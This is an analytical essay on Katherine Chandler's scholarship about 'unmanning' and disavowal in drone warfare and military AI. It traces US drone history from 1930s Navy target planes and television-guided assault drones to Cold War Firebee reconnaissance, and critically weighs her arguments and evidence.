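# Katherine Chandler on humans and machines in drone warfare and military AI

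## Katherine Chandler's work and what she means by "unmanning"

Katherine (Kate) Chandler is a media scholar who studies drones and the military uses of artificial intelligence. She is an associate professor in Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service, where she directs the Culture and Politics programme, and a fellow of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). UNIDIR's profile page, *Katherine Chandler*, also mentions her 2021 report for the institute on gender and military AI, and a three-year Danish research project on how humans and machines share agency in military AI. Her first book, *Unmanning* (2020), follows pilotless aircraft, most of them American, from 1936 to 1992. In it, she asks why engineers, officers and journalists call a weapon "unmanned" when it takes so many people to fly, and what follows from describing it that way.

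In 2009, Chandler was a doctoral student in rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, when the artist Paul Chan, after a guest lecture, asked for help filming an intervention about drone warfare outside Las Vegas. She volunteered, and the trip changed her plans for graduate school, as Chandler (2014) recalls in the acknowledgements of the resulting dissertation, *Drone Flight and Failure*. Beryl Pong, who reviewed Chandler's later book for Society and Space, adds from a podcast interview that Chandler had been visiting landscapes marked by violence, including the minefields of Bosnia, and that in Nevada she went to the nuclear test site. There she learned that crews were flying the drones of the war on terror from Creech Air Force Base, which she describes as a converted corner of the site. She turned to historical archives partly because very little about those flights was public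 at the time.

### A strike and its evidence

The dissertation opens with the Predator, a surveillance drone that the United States had recently fitted with Hellfire missiles. On 4 February 2002, a Predator crew fired on a small group of men in southeastern Afghanistan. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran the aircraft, and the agency, not the Air Force, decided to fire. Operators, along with analysts in the United States, had watched the men on screens for hours. One figure looked like a tall man with a beard, and between 6 and 8 February television news reported that the missile might have killed Osama bin Laden.

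Villagers, however, told the Washington Post that the dead were three local peasants, Ahmad, Daraz and Jahan Gir, who had been gathering scrap metal from the war. Nobody ever confirmed later reports that the strike had killed an al-Qaeda finance official.

American officials defended the strike. Victoria Clarke, press secretary to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, called the men "an appropriate target, based on the observation". Asked why villagers would say that three innocent men had died, officials suggested that the villagers wanted the compensation that the United States paid to survivors of mistaken attacks. Chandler is interested in the circularity of this defence. The crew fired because of what the camera showed, and officials then cited the same images as proof that it had fired at the right people. The same system was used to define the enemy, provide the evidence and authorise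 the attack.

The circle is incomplete, though, because soldiers also checked on the ground. Rear Admiral John Stufflebeem based his statement to reporters that the dead were "not innocents" on a search by soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, who had gone through caves and a nearby village and talked to people there. Chandler treats the search as corroboration of the pictures. It could have contradicted them, since soldiers on the ground can find out things that a camera in the air cannot. But the searchers worked for the same government as the people who had fired, and the villagers' word was given little weight against theirs.

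None of this slowed the programme. The defence budget sent to Congress on the day of the strike included over a billion dollars for unmanned aircraft, and Rumsfeld argued for the money by saying that a Predator able to fire on what it found had a "different lethality".

### The argument

Chandler uses "unmanning" for the practices that make a drone system appear to run without people, even though people are still involved. In her book she calls it, in a phrase that Pong quotes, "a contingent set of situated practices imperfectly made by human, media, and machine". Her other key term, "disavowal", means denying the human and political choices in a weapon by presenting them as technology. In a disavowal, unlike an ordinary lie, the speaker continues to rely on the thing denied. For example, the Air Force trains, pays and rosters drone crews while its budget documents list unmanned aircraft.

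In August 2015, for example, the Wall Street Journal reported the death of Junaid Hussain under the headline "Hacker Killed by Drone Was Islamic State's 'Secret Weapon'". The headline attributes the killing to the aircraft and calls Hussain a weapon. It leaves out the analysts who identified him, the lawyers who cleared the strike and the crew who carried it out.

Put as a chain of premises, the argument runs like this:

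1. Every "unmanned" system depends on people, machines and media acting together. Media here means the radio links, television pictures and photographs that join an operator to an aircraft.
2. To call the system unmanned is to leave the people out of the description.
3. With the people left out, political choices about whom to watch and whom to kill look like technical matters.
4. Crashes, missed targets and wrong intelligence bring the people back into view.

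For her opening premise, Chandler draws on science and technology studies, especially the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who held that people's dealings with one another always involve objects and their dealings with objects always involve other people. She also cites Timothy Cullen, an Air Force fighter pilot and ethnographer who studied the crews of the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor. Cullen found that operators learn to "become the camera" and fly by acting through a mass of images, messages and sensor readings.

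Chandler writes what she calls a genealogy, a kind of history that Friedrich Nietzsche began and Michel Foucault developed. Foucault told historians to look for breaks, accidents and documents that had been scratched out and copied over, rather than trace a thing's growth from a single origin, because he expected to find a muddle of other things at any beginning. Failures suit this approach because of the records they produce. A maker's description of a machine can go unchallenged while the machine works, but after a crash somebody has to write down who was at the controls, which signal dropped out and what the machine was for. Even a successful flight in the 1930s could show that people were still involved, since the Navy's pilotless planes often carried a "safety pilot" in case the radio control failed.

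### Other ways of telling the story

Most histories of the drone trace its development forwards in time. Lawrence Newcome, for example, draws a tree in which target drones, cruise missiles and modern unmanned aircraft branch out from the radio-controlled plane. Chandler thinks the records are too untidy for that. A 1988 government report classified more than a hundred models, some from as early as 1917, and the meaning of "drone" has also changed. The American military used the word for a plane that gunners shoot at for practice, and still does, but popular use extended it to aircraft that fire weapons. A tree drawn backwards from the Predator makes each earlier machine look like a step towards it, though the builders could not have known what would follow and often had other aims.

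Critics of drone warfare, by contrast, tend to take the machine's powers for granted. The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou's *A Theory of the Drone*, published in French in 2013, deals with nearly ten years of American strikes, as Wills (2018) notes in *The Drone Penal Colony*. Chamayou describes a "necro-ethics", an ethics of killing that starts from the safety of the pilot. Pong cites the book as an example of writing that treats the drone as an all-seeing god's eye, and considers Chandler's attention to glitches and navigation errors a corrective. Pong has a point, because a critic who assumes the drone has perfect sight accepts the main claim used to sell it. The geographer Derek Gregory was also uneasy with drone criticism. In *Drone geographies*, he complained that critics were "unduly preoccupied" with the drone as an object and set out to describe the wider military machinery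 around it.

Chandler disagrees more deeply with the lawyers. *Living under Drones*, a report by the law schools of Stanford and New York University, collected evidence of civilian deaths and argued that the strikes violated human rights. Chandler values the report but objects that it judges drones by the law as though the law were fixed. The American case for targeted killing depends on the claim that a person on a screen poses an imminent threat. If officials come to judge imminence by what drone cameras show, drone warfare has already changed the standard the lawyers hope to judge it by. This is a problem for the legal critics and also for Chandler, who supports efforts to hold the American government responsible for civilian deaths and needs some standard to do it by.

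### *A Drone Manifesto*

In 2016 Chandler extended the argument to the opponents of drones. *A Drone Manifesto* takes its title and main idea from Donna Haraway's "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985). In that essay in feminist theory, Haraway used the cyborg, which is part organism and part machine, to attack the habit of sorting the world into opposites such as human and machine or man and woman. Chandler proposes that a drone is a cyborg whose makers will not admit it. She also considers the word "unmanned" gendered, calling it a variation on the opposition between men and women. She criticizes protesters for keeping the opposites and only switching sides, so that the drone becomes a cold machine threatening the warm human home.

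Chandler discusses two examples. The first is George Brant's play *Grounded* (2013), in which a fighter pilot becomes pregnant, moves to a Reaper crew in Nevada and breaks down. At the end she refuses to fire because she mistakes a child on her screen for her own daughter. Chandler asks why the same woman felt nothing when, from a cockpit, she rained missiles on "the minarets and concrete below me". The second example is a protest by the antiwar group CODEPINK. In December 2013, a strike on a wedding procession in Yemen killed twelve civilians. The following May, the activists staged a wedding outside the White House, with a blonde bride in white, and had the couple fall under an imaginary missile to make Americans imagine the same thing happening to them. Chandler objects that it was not the same thing, because the performance put white Americans in the place of the Yemeni dead and left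 out the politics of Yemen, whose own government had, by unofficial American accounts, supplied intelligence for the strikes.

CODEPINK could fairly reply that the substitution was the point. People who do not know Yemen may be moved by a wedding, and Chandler offers no evidence that an account of Yemeni regional politics would lead more of them to protest. With her own closing slogan, "I am not not a drone", she asks citizens to acknowledge their part in the system, a demanding idea that is hard to convey on a protest sign.

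### How well the argument holds

It is hard to dispute that every drone depends on people, but so does every rifle, and Chandler grants that drones are not unique in this. Her argument therefore depends on the name "unmanned", and her own evidence about it is mixed. Predator pilots wore patches with the motto "We're not drones … We shoot back". Her dissertation closes with a minute of infrared footage from Baghdad, dated April 2008, which the Defense Department put on its website under a title announcing that soldiers had fired a missile from an unmanned aircraft and killed two terrorists. The title openly mentions the soldiers, and Chandler finds the concealment elsewhere. Someone blacked out the instrument readings, there is no sound, and the clip shows one minute of a flight that could last twenty-four hours. It also repeats the shot of a man firing a gun, so that the missile appears to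 be a response. This is a sharp reading of how an editor can frame a killing, but it depends very little on the word "unmanned".

Chandler gives too little support for the step from hidden people to hidden politics. The press releases, technical reports, films and memoirs she reads can establish how companies and officers described their aircraft, but not what the public believed. One reviewer, quoted on Rutgers University Press's page for the book, credits the term "unmanned" with "a veneer of deniability". Yet in February 2002 the Pentagon defended the strike to reporters rather than denying it. By 2014, Chandler writes, questions about CIA strikes got no official response. Official secrecy increased over those twelve years, while the vocabulary hardly changed.

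Craig Jones, one contributor to Antipode's *Book Review Symposium* (March 2022), takes up Chandler's refusal to write history as progress and extends her account of failure through the themes of corruption and secrecy. Another, Geoff Boyce, places the drone within American counterinsurgency and the legal arrangements that ensure impunity. If those arrangements explain why nobody is held accountable for a strike, a more honest name for the aircraft would change little. In her closing reply, Chandler explains the book's method and traces its path from a protest in 2002 to the pandemic of 2020.

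Katharine Hall's *Book review* (2021) instead proposes broadening the concept. Hall agrees that politics becomes visible when the technology fails, and suggests that unmanning might also describe police body cameras, which record violence and may enable it. The parallel is suggestive, but a police officer with a camera is in plain sight, and nobody calls patrols unmanned. If the term covered body cameras, it would mean any use of media to deny responsibility and would lose its connection to the word Chandler set out to explain.

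Chandler acknowledges that her dissertation "sidelines countless other experimental efforts". She chose the Navy's drones and the Firebee, a jet-powered target plane of the Cold War, because both served as training targets, were tested for other uses and saw action in war. These criteria are reasonable and don't include failure. The book, however, follows five projects that people at the time judged to have failed, so she was bound to find failure. Pong, who admires the depth of the archival work, concedes that its narrow range may give "a more constricted view of drone history". Choosing failed projects doesn't weaken the claim that people and machines act together, which successful systems would support equally well, but it rules out any conclusion about how often drones fail or whether they fail more than other weapons.

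*The Hand Behind Unmanned*, a newer book co-written by Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, is roughly comparable to Chandler's work. It covers mines, torpedoes, missiles, satellites and bombs as well as drones, and explains what the Pentagon bought by the beliefs and loyalties of officers in the rival services. Its history also centres on people, and it includes many weapons that worked. In a review published by the CIA (2026), the reviewer criticises the early chapters for fitting quite different weapons into a single story, a fault that Chandler's method guards against.

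Chandler also uses "failure" for very different things: a plane in the sea, a cancelled contract, a photograph of the wrong valley and the deaths of three scrap collectors. It is odd to call the Firebee a failure when its reconnaissance versions flew more than 3,000 missions over Southeast Asia. On 4 February 2002, the aircraft and its link worked, and the missile hit the men the crew had aimed at. If the villagers were right, the error was in judging who the men were, and it came to light because reporters went and asked. Another reviewer on the publisher's page makes this distinction, writing that when today's drone experiments fail, they seldom crash but instead "maim, kill, and destroy".

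The hardest question is who is responsible when drone strikes kill civilians. In a 2022 interview with the podcast The Good Robot, *Kate Chandler on Drone Warfare and Undoing Everyday Militarism*, Chandler said that drones and AI are not agents except through their connection to humans. She added that this does not mean individuals control them, because political and economic relationships shape the systems in ways that even their engineers feel unable to direct. If both statements are true, the machine is not responsible, but it is still unclear which people are. In *A Drone Manifesto*, she writes that other governments' involvement does not absolve the United States of responsibility for civilian deaths. This is a partial answer, since people can hold a government to account without knowing which analyst misread a picture. A map of the network can show them where to start asking, but to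 blame a particular commander or contractor, they would have to know what that person knew, what they could have stopped and whose job it was to check.

An American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 illustrates how much that leaves open. Drone Wars UK, in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, relays Bloomberg's reporting on Maven, the targeting software that Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command had relied too much on its AI, and that some had expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Two people who knew Palantir's contracts said that the government remained primarily responsible for the quality of the information going in, but that users often form their own ideas of what such a tool will do for them. None of these people described a machine acting alone, but they differed over whose job it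 had been to notice that the intelligence was old.

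## Target planes and television-guided drones, 1936–1944

Delmar Fahrney, the officer in charge of the US Navy's first drones, reported every month on who had been steering and what had broken, so it is easier to see who did what in those drones than in modern targeting software. He kept over a hundred boxes of papers and in 1957 finished a 1,600-page history of the work, which the Navy never published. Chandler relies mainly on this archive in the first two chapters of her dissertation, which cover the same projects as the first two chapters of her book.

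### Built to be shot down

In late 1935 Admiral William Standley, the US Navy's senior officer, went to London for disarmament talks and saw British gunners practising on a radio-controlled plane called the Queen Bee. American gunners practised on a sleeve towed behind a piloted plane, which could not imitate a bomber diving at a ship. Standley ordered a similar plane to the Queen Bee in 1936. Howeth (1963), in *Radio Controlled Aircraft*, a chapter of a history of naval electronics, quotes the Navy's gunnery bureau objecting that the cost would be "out of all proportion to the benefits".

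Fahrney recalled that he and A. Hoyt Taylor of the Naval Research Laboratory went through a list of insect names that November, with the Queen Bee in mind, and settled on "drone". Chandler thinks the name implied an obedient machine with a human controller in the queen's place, because a drone bee serves the hive, mates and dies. But Fahrney wrote the story down twenty years later, and the only reason he gave for the choice was that the word fitted and was easy to use. His first monthly report is better evidence of how obedient he expected the machine to be, because it planned for a loss of control. If the plane received no signal for two minutes, a timer would put it into a turn, and after twenty minutes it would cut the throttle and set the controls for landing.

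To steer the plane, a controller sent tones of different pitch by radio. Filters in the drone's receiver separated the tones, and each tone worked a hydraulic control, such as the ailerons, the hinged wing surfaces that bank an aircraft. Fahrney first gave the controller a wheel and yoke like those in a cockpit. A momentary signal turned out to be enough, so his team replaced them with a small stick worked by finger and thumb, which they called "beep control".

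On the first test flight, in March 1937, Fred Wallace was on board as safety pilot while Fahrney steered from a second plane. When Wallace switched on the radio gear, the drone lurched about like "a drunken pilot", as Fahrney put it. Somebody had crossed the aileron controls, so a signal to turn right sent the plane left. Each time the plane lurched, Wallace switched off the gear and levelled it, which kept him alive but made the fault harder to find.

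The drone first flew with nobody on board on 15 November 1937. The engineers called it a "nolo" flight, a pun on "solo" that later came to stand for "no live operator". Fahrney opened the throttle from the ground, Wallace took over from the control plane, and control returned to the ground for landing. When the controller cut the throttle, the drone's nose dropped and the front wheel broke off. Chandler argues that a pilot on board would have corrected the dip at once. The ground controller also faced the approaching drone, so he had to swap left and right in his head, as if he were sitting in it. The Navy had replaced one pilot with three people: a controller on the ground, a controller in the air and a pilot to fly the control plane.

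Gunners first fired at a drone on 24 August 1938, from the USS Ranger. They had done well against towed target sleeves but missed the drone on both runs, and their captain noted that it had not kept to the steady course he expected. On the second run, smoke from the shell bursts hid the drone from its controllers, who lost control of it, and it crashed into the sea. In September the USS Utah's gunners shot down a diving drone, and the ship's captain concluded that doubts about the Navy's defences were mistaken. The following March the Utah fired some 1,500 rounds at diving drones without hitting any. In 1940 a special board found the fleet's anti-aircraft guns "ineffective against determined attack by modern aircraft".

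Chandler calls these trials prescient because the Navy's gunners shot down only 29 of 353 Japanese planes at Pearl Harbor in December 1941. That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, since the attack caught the fleet by surprise and in harbour, but the trials are convincing enough without it.

In her book, as quoted in Society and Space, Chandler describes this first drone as "an aircraft built to be shot down", so losing one was not necessarily a failure. The drone did its job if gunners destroyed it, and it was also useful if they missed, because that exposed a weakness in the fleet. Only losses from other causes were failures of the drone. In 99 trials between 1938 and 1940, gunfire hit 17 drones, while 19 were lost to mechanical faults, bad weather and unknown causes. Target drones were still a success, and by 1945 a company founded by the Hollywood actor Reginald Denny had built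 more than 10,000 of a smaller type.

### A television-guided attack, step by step

The Navy began work on an armed version, the assault drone, in 1940. The model that saw combat, the TDR-1, had a pressed-wood body made by Wurlitzer, the piano company, over a metal frame made by Schwinn, the bicycle company, according to Air & Space's *The First Drone Strike—in 1944*. The Navy used these companies because it did not want to burden aircraft factories with an unproven weapon. Special Task Air Group One (STAG-1) flew the TDR-1.

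On 30 July 1944, STAG-1 filmed a demonstration attack on a wrecked Japanese freighter at Guadalcanal. Chandler describes the film almost shot by shot, and that description and other accounts of the equipment give a fairly complete picture of the attack.

1. A controller on the ground started the take-off by radio, and the drone's receiver turned the signals into movements of the throttle and control surfaces. The film-makers kept people out of the picture until one drone's nose wheel failed and men came into view to deal with it.
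2. Once the drone was in the air, the ground controller passed it to the crew of an Avenger, a piloted torpedo bomber, a handover that Peter Layton also describes. One man flew the Avenger and another steered the drone.
3. A camera in the drone's nose turned the view ahead into a signal, and a transmitter sent it to a five-inch screen in the Avenger's rear cockpit. The operator had to find the ship in a coarse green picture. He did so at 13:58, two minutes before the planned strike.
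4. The Avenger stayed about seven miles from the target, out of range of anti-aircraft guns. The operator used the stick to keep the ship in the crosshairs, and the drone's controls followed his signals.
5. The drone dived into the ship and its 2,000-pound bomb went off, destroying the camera. The operator's screen went blank. A hit and a broken transmitter looked the same to him, so somebody else had to watch the target.

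Accounts of the day differ, even though a second camera was filming. Chandler counts two hits out of four. The unit's war diary, quoted by Pacific Wrecks, records three hits and one drone that flew past. Air & Space reports that three drones struck the freighter and two exploded, which probably explains the difference.

The attack is a good example of shared action because neither the operator nor the machine could have done it alone. The operator was seven miles away and could see the ship only through the camera, which could not tell a ship from a rock. Chandler borrows the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's idea that a poor picture demands more of its viewer. The operator had to fill in what the screen left vague, and was absorbed in the dive while safely out of it. Decades later, the control pilot Billy Joe Thomas said that he "got shot down once or twice", then added that in a piloted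 plane "it would have been a funeral".

Operators could also guess wrongly when the television picture was unclear. On 3 September 1944, an American crew was guiding a bomber towards German submarine pens on Helgoland. Because the picture was bad, they mistook neighbouring Dune Island for the target. They lost the picture altogether eight seconds before impact, and the bomber came down by a barracks.

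James Hall, a STAG-1 operator, described a worse case in *American Kamikaze*, his 1984 memoir. On 15 October 1944 his drone veered at the last minute, stopped responding to the stick and crashed into the red cross on the roof of a hospital. The official record attributes the crash to television failure and places it at "the south end of Hospital Ridge", without mentioning a building. Hall's account rests on his memory forty years later. If he was right, people chose the target area and flew the drone there, a mechanical fault determined where it crashed, and whoever wrote the report blamed the wrong fault and left out the hospital. This supports Chandler's argument about disavowal better than the word "drone" does.

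### Counting the hits

STAG-1 launched 46 drones in the Solomon Islands area between 27 September and 26 October 1944. How many hit depends on what one counts.

The fullest breakdown comes from a Navy memo of 30 October 1944, summarised in Kamikaze Images' *American Kamikaze*, a review of Hall's memoir. Nine drones were lost on the way, anti-aircraft fire brought down three, and five never found the target because the television failed. Observers could confirm the result for only 11 of the remaining 29: seven hits, three near misses and one wide miss. The Navy estimated that 11 of the other 18 were hits. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*' total of 18 hits is evidently the sum of the confirmed and estimated hits. Derek Gregory, in Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and atomic bombs*, writes that 29 drones destroyed their targets, which seems to count every drone that arrived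 as a hit.

| What is counted | Drones | Share of 46 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed hits | 7 | 15% | Kamikaze Images |
| Confirmed and estimated hits | 18 | 39% | *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* |
| Hits or damaging near misses | about 15 | about a third | Air & Space |
| Targets "destroyed" | 29 | 63% | Geographical Imaginations |

Chandler reports that 29 drones detonated and that the commanders considered the hit rate of almost 50 percent a success. Differing accounts of the first mission suggest how such numbers grow. Pacific Wrecks lists one drone lost, one that landed 30 yards off and failed to explode, one direct hit and one "probable" hit, but notes that other accounts report two direct hits and a destroyed gun battery.

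In Europe, the Army and Navy put the same television equipment into worn-out B-17 bombers packed with explosives. A pilot took off and then parachuted out over England, leaving the plane to controllers in the air. Chandler counts thirteen flights in her introduction but twelve missions in her second chapter, where she says only one hit its intended target, an oil refinery. Two Navy pilots, Joseph Kennedy and Wilford Willy, died in an earlier test when the explosives went off before they could jump.

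### Why the Navy gave up

Admiral Ernest King, by then head of the Navy, cancelled the programme before the first combat mission, so its combat record cannot have been the reason. STAG-1 was already in the Pacific and got permission for a thirty-day trial after its commander, Robert Jones, showed the July film to a general.

Fahrney blamed a clash of personalities. Captain Oscar Smith, the programme's chief promoter, was not an aviator. Admiral John Towers, one of the Navy's first pilots, was, in Fahrney's words, "reluctant to concede that an aviator would be displaced by a robot". Chandler uses this to show that people in different parts of the Navy saw the same machine differently. This is plausible, but Fahrney was hardly neutral. Towers had forbidden him to discuss the programme with King's office, and he spent much of his later life seeking credit for inventing the guided missile.

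Howeth's figures make Towers look more reasonable. In 1942 the Bureau of Aeronautics, which Towers ran, estimated that the plan would require 10,000 people, including 1,300 aviators, and about $235 million. The Navy was short of all of these, and Towers asked for 500 drones instead of the thousands under discussion. The drones were also slow because they had to use engines and materials that aircraft makers did not need. In January 1943 the Navy's inspectors recommended putting the controls into a fast bomber instead.

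Hall instead accused General Douglas MacArthur of manipulating a sick President Roosevelt at a strategy meeting in Hawaii in July 1944. Kamikaze Images finds little evidence for this and points out that the Allies were already winning with piloted planes and ordinary bombs. Their success without drones is the most convincing explanation for the timing. Rivalry may have slowed the drone's development, but by 1944 it was late, and nobody needed it badly enough to overrule its opponents.

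### The "American Kamikaze" argument

Ten years earlier, on 25 April 1934, Vladimir Zworykin, a television pioneer at the Radio Corporation of America, had proposed a small gliding bomb guided by a television camera in its nose. RCA (1946) later printed his memorandum in full. He wrote that radio-controlled planes were useless once out of sight, and that the Japanese had evidently solved this problem, "according to newspaper reports", with a Suicide Corps. He thought Americans could hardly be expected to do the same and would "have to rely on our technical superiority". He estimated that the control equipment would weigh less than one pilot.

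In December 1941 Smith made the comparison more bluntly, telling the Navy that radio control would provide "a suicide pilot who will not falter". Chandler wonders whether Zworykin borrowed the idea from Smith, but the dates rule this out unless RCA altered the memorandum before printing it.

In the dissertation, Chandler focuses mostly on the contradiction that American engineers set out to copy what they believed the enemy did, then offered the copy as proof of how different they were. In the book, she puts more weight on race. According to Society and Space, she argues there that Zworykin drew on a racial stereotype of the Japanese suicide bomber to promote a drone that would outdo the bomber, and that the drone's backers could present it as morally superior because no American had to die in it.

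The dates support Chandler's argument. Japan had no organised suicide corps until 1944, so Zworykin and Smith were describing an enemy based on rumour. When RCA published the memorandum, the company's president, David Sarnoff, presented the rumour as a prediction, writing that Zworykin "foresaw the threat" of the kamikaze.

The stereotype explains much less about the weapon itself, though. It takes up a few sentences in a paper otherwise about lenses, gyroscopes and radio valves, and it follows an ordinary engineering problem, how to steer something you can't see. It also didn't persuade the Navy, which turned Zworykin down in 1934, objecting to the weapon's weight, complexity and weak penetration, and again in 1937. Fahrney arrived at the idea of the assault drone through target planes and the aerial torpedoes of the First World War, which predated any talk of a Suicide Corps. And some TDR-1s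 dropped bombs rather than deliberately crashing into a target. Layton writes that one dropped ten on Japanese guns at Ballale Island on 19 October 1944.

The moral half of the argument needs more evidence than Chandler gives. Zworykin claimed technical superiority, and she says that saving pilots' lives was absent from official discussions of the drone, although Jones's final report did mention "minimal risk to the pilot and crew". Hall's title doesn't provide that evidence either, because he never explained it. A veterans' website traces the phrase to a wartime broadcast by "Tokyo Rose", the Allied nickname for Japan's English-language radio announcers. Kamikaze Images doubts the story, because Japanese newspapers did not announce the first kamikaze attacks until three days after STAG-1 had flown its last drone.

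## Surveillance drones from the Cold War to the Predator, and drones in Africa

In 1946 the American military exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in tests known as Operation Crossroads. It used remotely controlled planes to photograph and measure the blasts, a job no pilot could have survived. General William Kepner told reporters that the drone would take recording instruments "where men cannot go." Geographical Imaginations recounts that both the Navy and the air force supplied drones, and that the air force favoured heavy bombers, as it had in 1944.

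Kepner meant aircrew, but other people had lived on Bikini until the United States moved them off it for the tests. In her book, Chandler studies a scrapbook of the operation, now in the National Air and Space Museum, in which photographs of the islanders' last days at home are in a separate section headed "Natives". Society and Space quotes her conclusion that "their erasure by the United States was paradoxically carried out by documentation". She also follows the islanders' displacement and the tests' lasting effects on their health. Hall quotes her argument that the Americans could imagine global control only by "erasing the land below".

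The scrapbook is good evidence of how the testers saw the islanders, but it is of little use for understanding drones. The harm came from the decision to explode atomic bombs on the atoll, and the islanders would have lost their home even if no drone had flown. Bikini does show that a drone can keep its crew safe while the people below are harmed, a pattern that recurs in Vietnam.

### The bee with an electronic brain

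Ryan Aeronautical, a San Diego company, won a contract in 1948 to build a jet-powered target, because gunners could no longer prepare for jets by shooting at propeller planes. The target, called the Firebee, had no cockpit, so it never carried a safety pilot as the Navy's first drones had. When the Defense Department lifted the secrecy around it in 1953, the company's magazine introduced it as "The Bee with an Electronic Brain", a machine that responded to "ghost like controls" miles away.

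A controller on the ground used a small box with a stick and switches to send the Firebee five radio commands: climb, dive, turn, fly straight and level, or change the engine speed. The drone soon flew out of sight, so he followed it through radar and altimeter readings. Because they couldn't see the drone, controllers in the early tests easily stalled it, meaning that the wings lost their lift. Ryan's engineers therefore worked out in advance which engine power and speed went with each rate of climb or dive, and these preset responses became the drone's "brain". When the controller ordered a climb, the drone made the matching adjustments itself, and he watched the new readings and chose the next command. A catapult or a larger plane launched the Firebee, and it came down by parachute.

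Chandler traces the language of Ryan's publicity for the Firebee to cybernetics, the study of control and communication that the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948. Cybernetics treats both animals and machines as systems that take in signals and respond to them. Ryan's publicists described the Firebee in this way, and in one caption they wrote that a "black box" transmitted the commands, without mentioning anyone holding it. In *A Drone Manifesto*, Chandler argues that such descriptions turned the operator into a ghost and prepared the way for the word "unmanned".

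Her account of the machine is convincing, because a person and a preset program shared control and "electronic brain" describes only the program. But the publicists left people out less thoroughly than she suggests. The same article mentions "other men on the ground" who tracked the drone, and another caption describes the aircraft as "linked with human intelligence". Few readers can have been misled, since the Firebee attracted relatively little public interest, according to Humanity's *Author Archives* summary of her article on the press release.

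Chandler also examines a technical history of the Firebee by two Ryan engineers, C. T. Turner and G. R. Cota, released in 1981. They wrote of the programme that, like Topsy, "it just grew". Topsy is the enslaved girl in *Uncle Tom's Cabin* who, when asked who made her, supposes that nobody did. In her book, Chandler connects the phrase with "a racially circumscribed ideal of social evolution". The idiom is weak evidence for this, because people used it of anything that grew without a plan. Her criticism of what Turner and Cota left out is stronger. They explained more than two dozen versions of the aircraft by changes to its wings and body, and hardly mentioned the officers and salesmen who had wanted those versions.

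### Nobody to capture

One of those officers, Lloyd Ryan, worked in Air Force reconnaissance. In 1959 he and his commander were discussing what they would do when the Soviet Union shot down a U-2, the spy plane the CIA had flown over Soviet territory since 1956. Ray Ballweg, whose company made the U-2's cameras, suggested using drones. Ryan remembered replying, "what drone?" Ballweg put the Air Force in touch with Ryan Aeronautical, and on 21 April 1960 its engineer Robert Schwanhausser told a Pentagon panel that flying crews over unfriendly countries created unnecessary risks.

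Ten days later, Soviet forces shot down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. The White House had said that a weather plane had strayed off course, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, exposed the story as false when he announced that Powers was alive. Khrushchev then walked out of a summit meeting with President Eisenhower in Paris. If the aircraft had been a drone, the Soviets would still have had a wreck with a camera, but no pilot to question or put on trial.

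Air Force planners wrote in a 1961 position paper that drones would help to win the president's approval for flights because "the political risk is minimized due to the absence of a possible prisoner". They listed "political, diplomatic and public acceptability" among the reasons to leave the pilot out.

This is some of Chandler's best evidence that "unmanned" was a political selling point as well as a technical description. A flight over another country violates its airspace whether or not anyone is on board, yet the planners expected the drone to cause less trouble. The example is less clearly a case of disavowal, because the planners were quite frank with one another about the politics. They hid the politics from outsiders, and relied more on secrecy than on word choice to do it.

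The capture of U-2 pilot Francis Gary Powers in 1960 did not bring Ryan Aeronautical quick success either. The company got a small exploratory contract that summer, but the defense secretary sent back the follow-up with the note "I thought we weren't going in this direction." Satellites and new piloted planes were competing for the same money. The Air Force did not pay for the conversion of four Firebees, at $1.1 million, until February 1962. It ordered 38 more drones after a missile killed U-2 pilot Rudolph Anderson during the Cuban missile crisis that October.

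### *Nobody's Perfect*

Chandler contrasts the electronic brain with *Nobody's Perfect*, a fifteen-minute comedy by Ryan Aeronautical that sets the company's crashes to ragtime and waltzes. People appear throughout the film. Engineers struggle with a collapsing wing, three men in black mourn over a wrecked Firebee, and a hijacker in fatigues walks into a control room with a sign reading "Take this drone to Havana".

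In one scene, two pairs of hands fight over the control panel while the narrator argues with himself about whether the elevator, the surface that tilts the nose, should be up or down. The film then cuts to a Firebee that drops from its launch plane, pitches up and explodes against the plane's wing. The footage came from a real accident. Two Ryan engineers aboard the launch plane reported in January 1966 that the drone had hit an engine. Debris tore a hole in the fuselage, and the crew landed half an hour after sending a distress call. One of the engineers, Bernie Paul, blamed a failed circuit, which the film-makers turned into a quarrel between operators.

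Chandler argues from scenes like this that people and machines fail together, and that a clean division between them is a story people tell. The publicists of 1953 told an easier story than what had happened by crediting the machine with work that people did, and the film-makers did the same by blaming people for something the machine had done.

The audience's reaction to the film is a problem for Chandler's larger argument that failure brings a drone's hidden politics into view. Two former Ryan employees said that Israeli air force officers saw it on a visit to San Diego in 1970, although the archive that holds the film dates it to 1972. The visitors said "It sold us," because they thought a company that could laugh at its mistakes must have fixed them. The film showed the company's failures and the customers noticed the people involved, but it still helped close an arms sale.

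### Vietnam and Buffalo Hunter

The converted Firebees began flying wartime missions in August 1964, days after American and North Vietnamese vessels clashed in the Gulf of Tonkin. Over the next nine years they flew more than 3,000 missions over Southeast Asia and China.

At first the drones flew from Okinawa in Japan. Crews began programming at about 3:30 a.m. One man read out the course while another set it on the machine, then they changed places to check it, and a second crew checked it again. Later that morning a larger plane carried the drone into the air and released it. A compass, an autopilot and a radar that measured the drone's movement over the ground kept it on course, and if the radar failed, it steered by distance and time alone. It came down by parachute over Taiwan, where a helicopter collected it, and a courier jet took the film to Omaha, Nebraska.

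The drones still went off course despite all this checking. On 21 September 1964 one flew about two degrees to the left of its planned track and turned eight nautical miles too early. An error of two degrees puts an aircraft three and a half miles to one side after a hundred miles. Eight days later another drone overshot a leg of its route by 34 nautical miles. Drones of this early model flew 78 missions, and the average one lasted 2.6 missions before it was lost or damaged beyond repair.

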